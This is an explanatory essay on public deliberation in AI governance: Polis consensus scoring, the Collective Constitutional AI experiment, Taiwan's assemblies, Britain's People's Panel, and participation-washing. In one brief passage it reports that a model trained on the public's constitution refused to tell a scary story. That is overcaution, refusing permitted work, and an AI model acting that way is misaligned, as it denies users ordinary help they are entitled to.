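Conveners also have more influence over the result than the open format suggests. Across the conversations Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45% of submitted statements, although the share in a typical conversation was much lower. Many of those statements may have been duplicates or nonsense. But Polis doesn't tell participants when a convener rejects their statement, so they can't object.

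### What the consensus score rewards

Polis gives each statement a group-aware consensus score. For each opinion group, it adds 1 to the number of people who agreed and divides by the number who voted plus 2. It then multiplies the groups' results together. The added numbers stop a few early votes from producing an extreme score. If only one person in a group has voted and that person agreed, the group's result is 2/3 instead of 1.

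Suppose that Polis has found one group of 50 people and another of 20, and that everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 50 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 71% | 46/52 × 6/22 = 0.24 |
| B | 33 | 14 | 67% | 34/52 × 15/22 = 0.45 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 43% | 11/52 × 21/22 = 0.20 |

Statement A is the most popular, but Statement B scores almost twice as high because most people in both groups support it. The score therefore stops a large group from pushing through a statement that a smaller group rejects.

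This scoring can also override the smaller group. Everyone in the group of 20 supports statement C, which might be a protection that only they need, but it gets the lowest score because most of the larger group disagrees. A minority that Polis has not identified as a separate group gets no protection. If three wheelchair users in the group of 50 object to a statement and the other 47 agree, that group's figure is still 0.92. The score also favours statements that nobody minds over statements that settle a disagreement.

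The number of groups also affects a statement's score. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.64 with two large groups and 0.33 with five. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from scratch using the final votes, he got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more accurate. But if an organiser keeps every statement above a fixed score, whether some statements are included could depend on how the software happened to divide people.

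Unpopular ideas also get less exposure. Under the rules Polis was meant to use from 2018 to early 2025, and has used again since July 2026, it is more likely to show people statements that others have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of one everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. This saves participants from voting on many bad ideas, but it gives an unusual idea little chance to recover from early disagreement.

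### A constitution drafted by 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Until then, Anthropic's employees had compiled the constitution, the list of principles the company used to train its Claude models.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that familiarity had submitted too much nonsense in earlier trials. This screening made the results more usable but excluded people who knew little about AI and would still be affected by it.

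Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275. They then kept the statements with a consensus score of about 0.723 or higher. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement could reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed. The organisers chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, rather than from a theory about how much agreement was enough.

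The result was a list of 75 principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Some principles were too vague to be much use, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." The consensus score also removed one statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, so a model trained on the list would have no guidance when individual and collective interests conflicted.

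*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly unfair, because a simple majority could not add a statement to the constitution if the other group opposed it. But the process protected only two groups, so a small minority could still lose every vote.

The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

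| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. The difference in helpfulness was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers' text implies that a higher harmlessness score is better. If so, the 22-point gap means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. But the researchers call the same score "harmfulness" in their table, so the direction of this small difference is uncertain.

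The public's model showed less bias, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the difference as "clear but small". The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story, probably because its constitution included a principle to choose the least scary response. Participants might have voted differently on that principle if they had seen its effect.

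None of the tests measured how well either model followed its constitution. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had still not examined whether models trained this way follow particular principles.

The experiment had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that the new version gives reasons for its principles instead of listing standalone rules. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. Anthropic is not known to have held another public vote for the new constitution.

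Participants had been told in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They helped decide only how a chatbot should talk to people, and had no say in whether Anthropic should train a more powerful model or how much risk it could take. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the experiment could distract from the need for public input on such decisions.

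### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

Taiwan's government has done more than most to turn public deliberation into policy. In 2015 it used Polis to find out what taxi drivers, passengers and others wanted done about Uber. It then included some of their proposals in its rules, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be*. In 2023 Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on alignment assemblies, which asked people about AI, both online and at meetings in several cities. Participants considered statements including "AI development should be slowed down by governments".

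The assembly with the clearest effect took place in March 2024 and dealt with online falsehoods, including scam advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 of those who volunteered. They talked online in small groups, and most supported requiring platforms to check who was paying for an advertisement and to share responsibility for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both ideas.

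The law's timing and content suggest that the assembly influenced it. But scams had already angered many voters, and the government already wanted to act against them. Tang, who has done the most to publicise the case, was also the minister responsible for the assembly. The assembly probably helped officials choose particular measures and defend them against the platforms. That is more than most mini-publics achieve, though it falls short of causing the law.

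vTaiwan, a volunteer-led project, asked people directly about AI regulation in a smaller exercise in December 2024. It collected online votes from 104 people on Polis and held a workshop in Taipei for 44. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the workshop was open to anyone. Its participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Taiwanese. Polis divided the online voters into five opinion groups. The results helped to guide the workshop's discussion, but they are not known to have changed any law.

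### The People's Panel on AI

Britain's first AI Safety Summit brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The public had little chance to contribute beforehand. City AM reported in an opinion piece that the only parts of the government's preparations open to the public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

Connected by Data, an advocacy group, responded by organising a People's Panel on AI with 11 members of the public chosen by lot. The panel members spent four days learning about AI, attended events alongside the summit and discussed what should be done. They recommended an international body to govern AI, more public education about it and help for workers whose jobs it changes. They also wanted the government to give citizens a central role in its decisions.

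In Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, panel member Margaret Colling said she had never expected to form coherent opinions on such a technical subject. Members stayed in touch with the organisers afterwards. But the government had not commissioned the panel and didn't have to respond to it. At a conference after the summit, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said she knew of no consultation process that gave people a meaningful say on subjects like AI. The panel is good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI policy, but there is no sign that it changed any policy.

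### Newer exercises

The European panel of 2026 had many more members and an official sponsor, but AI was only one of its many subjects. The Commission said the 23 recommendations would inform its work but did not promise to adopt any.

Another official exercise that year was about AI in British healthcare. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published the findings in June to help an independent commission advise it on new rules. The Health Foundation, a charity, ran deliberative sessions for members of the public. Across the programme, people wanted regulators to keep checking AI products after hospitals started using them. They also wanted human oversight, and rules that would not delay useful treatments for too long.

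The chair of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare promised that the evidence would "directly influence" its recommendations. Any influence from the deliberative sessions would be hard to isolate, because the commission also used polls, surveys and a call for evidence that drew 760 responses. If the regulator requires continuous checks, doctors or manufacturers may have been just as responsible for that as the public. But the commission asked for people's views before it wrote its recommendations, when those views could still affect them.

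In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their preferences with its written rules for its models, then said which changes to the rules it had made and which it had rejected. This was a better response than most sponsors give, but OpenAI chose the questions and had the final say on every change.

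Later that year, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened about 500 people in India and the United States online to discuss AI agents. Several technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft, supported the project. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than making medical or financial decisions, and they wanted people to stay in control. The companies were free to ignore these views, but it was worthwhile to ask people in India, who have no vote on American rules for AI.

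### Better informed, or only different?

People often change their minds during deliberation, but not necessarily because they have learned something. They may have given in to a confident speaker or wanted to fit in with their group. To tell the difference, researchers can ask both factual and opinion questions before and after the event. They should also ask people who did not take part, since the news can change opinions over the same period.

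Evidence from deliberation on subjects other than AI suggests that participants can learn about an issue as well as change their minds. In a 1994 deliberative poll, about 300 Britons spent a weekend discussing crime. Afterwards they answered more factual questions correctly, and the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. This doesn't prove that the new facts caused the change in opinion.

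Discussion can also make people more extreme. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an experiment in Colorado in which liberals discussed three political issues with other liberals and moved further left, while conservatives did the same with other conservatives and moved further right. It also cites newer research in which like-minded groups became less polarised when the discussion was well structured. Choosing participants by lottery helps because it usually brings together people who disagree, and a good facilitator makes sure they hear each other.

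The vTaiwan workshop compared answers before and after using two measures, the average change in people's opinions and the share of answers that matched the majority's. Suppose ten people rate a proposed AI law from 1 to 5. Five rate it 1 and five rate it 5, but after talking they all rate it 3. The average change is zero, even though everyone has changed their mind. The share of matching answers rises from 50% to 100%. Together, the two measures show that the group has converged, but neither shows whether anyone understands the law better, since people can agree on something false.

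The evidence on AI generally doesn't show whether deliberation leaves people knowing more. Colling and other members of the People's Panel said they felt more confident, but that doesn't show they had learned more. The public constitution experiment doesn't help, because participants voted without discussing anything. To test this convincingly, researchers would ask a panel, for example, what a safety evaluation can and can't detect, and compare its answers with those of similar people who didn't take part. They would ask both groups again several months later, when the excitement of taking part had worn off.

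### Participation-washing

The main criticism of these exercises is participation-washing, or consulting people only for show. This can leave the public worse off than no consultation would, because the sponsor can claim public support for a decision it had already made.

The sponsor's choice of question may matter more than whether it acts on the answer. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) discusses what researchers call a "participatory ceiling", in which people can influence how an organisation uses an AI system but not whether it adopts the system or what the system is designed to do. The paper's own evidence comes from ten interviews in one newsroom, but the idea fits the public constitution well, because a thousand people could make a chatbot friendlier but could not make its developer slow down.

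Timing can have the same effect. James Scott, an adviser to the British government's unit for responsible technology, spoke at the same conference as McLean. He said that public engagement is often superficial and comes after officials have made the key decisions.

The sponsor's aim also matters. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public in AI would bring the technology into line with what society expects, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". He works at IBM, which sells AI, but was writing in a personal capacity. People may well be happier to use a product they helped shape. But a company that mainly wants more customers has little reason to ask whether it should build the product at all. A panel that made people more anxious about a real danger would also have done its job.

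Defenders reply that even an advisory panel leaves a public record. If 150 randomly chosen people recommend independent testing and a government refuses, journalists and opposition politicians can ask why, and the government can't easily dismiss the panel as a lobby group. This is a fair answer when people notice the recommendations, but a weaker one when hardly anyone has heard of the panel, because the sponsor can then ignore it with almost no consequences.

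Organisers can also give participants more control over the question. Helena Hollis of Connected by Data pointed out that asking what AI can do favours people who already understand the technology, while anybody can discuss what kind of life they want and how AI might help. A sponsor could let participants add their own questions, or let an earlier panel choose the next panel's subject.

### Making the sponsor answer

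Some designs oblige the sponsor to respond, and the strongest would let citizens put a proposal to the voters.

| Design | Who chooses the question | What must happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | An advocacy group | Nothing |
| European panel, 2026 | The Commission | Nothing specific; the Commission says the proposals will inform its work |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | Parliament | The government replies to each recommendation |
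| East Belgium's permanent citizens' council | Citizens chosen by lot | Parliament debates the recommendations and explains any rejection |
| A permanent body proposed in Belgium | Depends on the final design | A referendum, if the body calls one |

Ireland's assembly is the best-known success. City AM's *AI governance* describes how 99 citizens heard expert evidence on abortion and recommended a change that voters then approved in a referendum. The government had agreed in advance to reply to every recommendation and to give an expected date for any referendum it agreed to hold, but it was free to reject the recommendations. Campaigners had also pressed for the change for decades, so the assembly was only one of several causes.

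The council in East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, goes further because its members choose the subjects that later assemblies discuss. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions a stronger option, in which a permanent body of citizens could decide whether to put a proposal to a referendum. None of these arrangements was created for AI, but any of them could take up questions such as how much risk a developer may impose on the public.

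A promise with no legal force is less reliable. President Emmanuel Macron told 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Making the recommendations binding would prevent this but create another problem. Nobody elected the members of a mini-public, and voters can't remove them if their decision turns out badly. A small group might also misunderstand a technical point that a legislature would have got right. A duty to reply avoids both problems because elected politicians still make the decision, but they have to do so publicly and give reasons that other people can examine.

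Such a duty would be harder to impose on a frontier developer, which has no parliament to hold a debate. A company could promise to answer a panel's recommendations within 60 days, but this would be another voluntary commitment. The promise might become enforceable if the company included it in the safety plan that California requires it to publish and follow. Nothing currently requires a developer to do that or to convene a panel.
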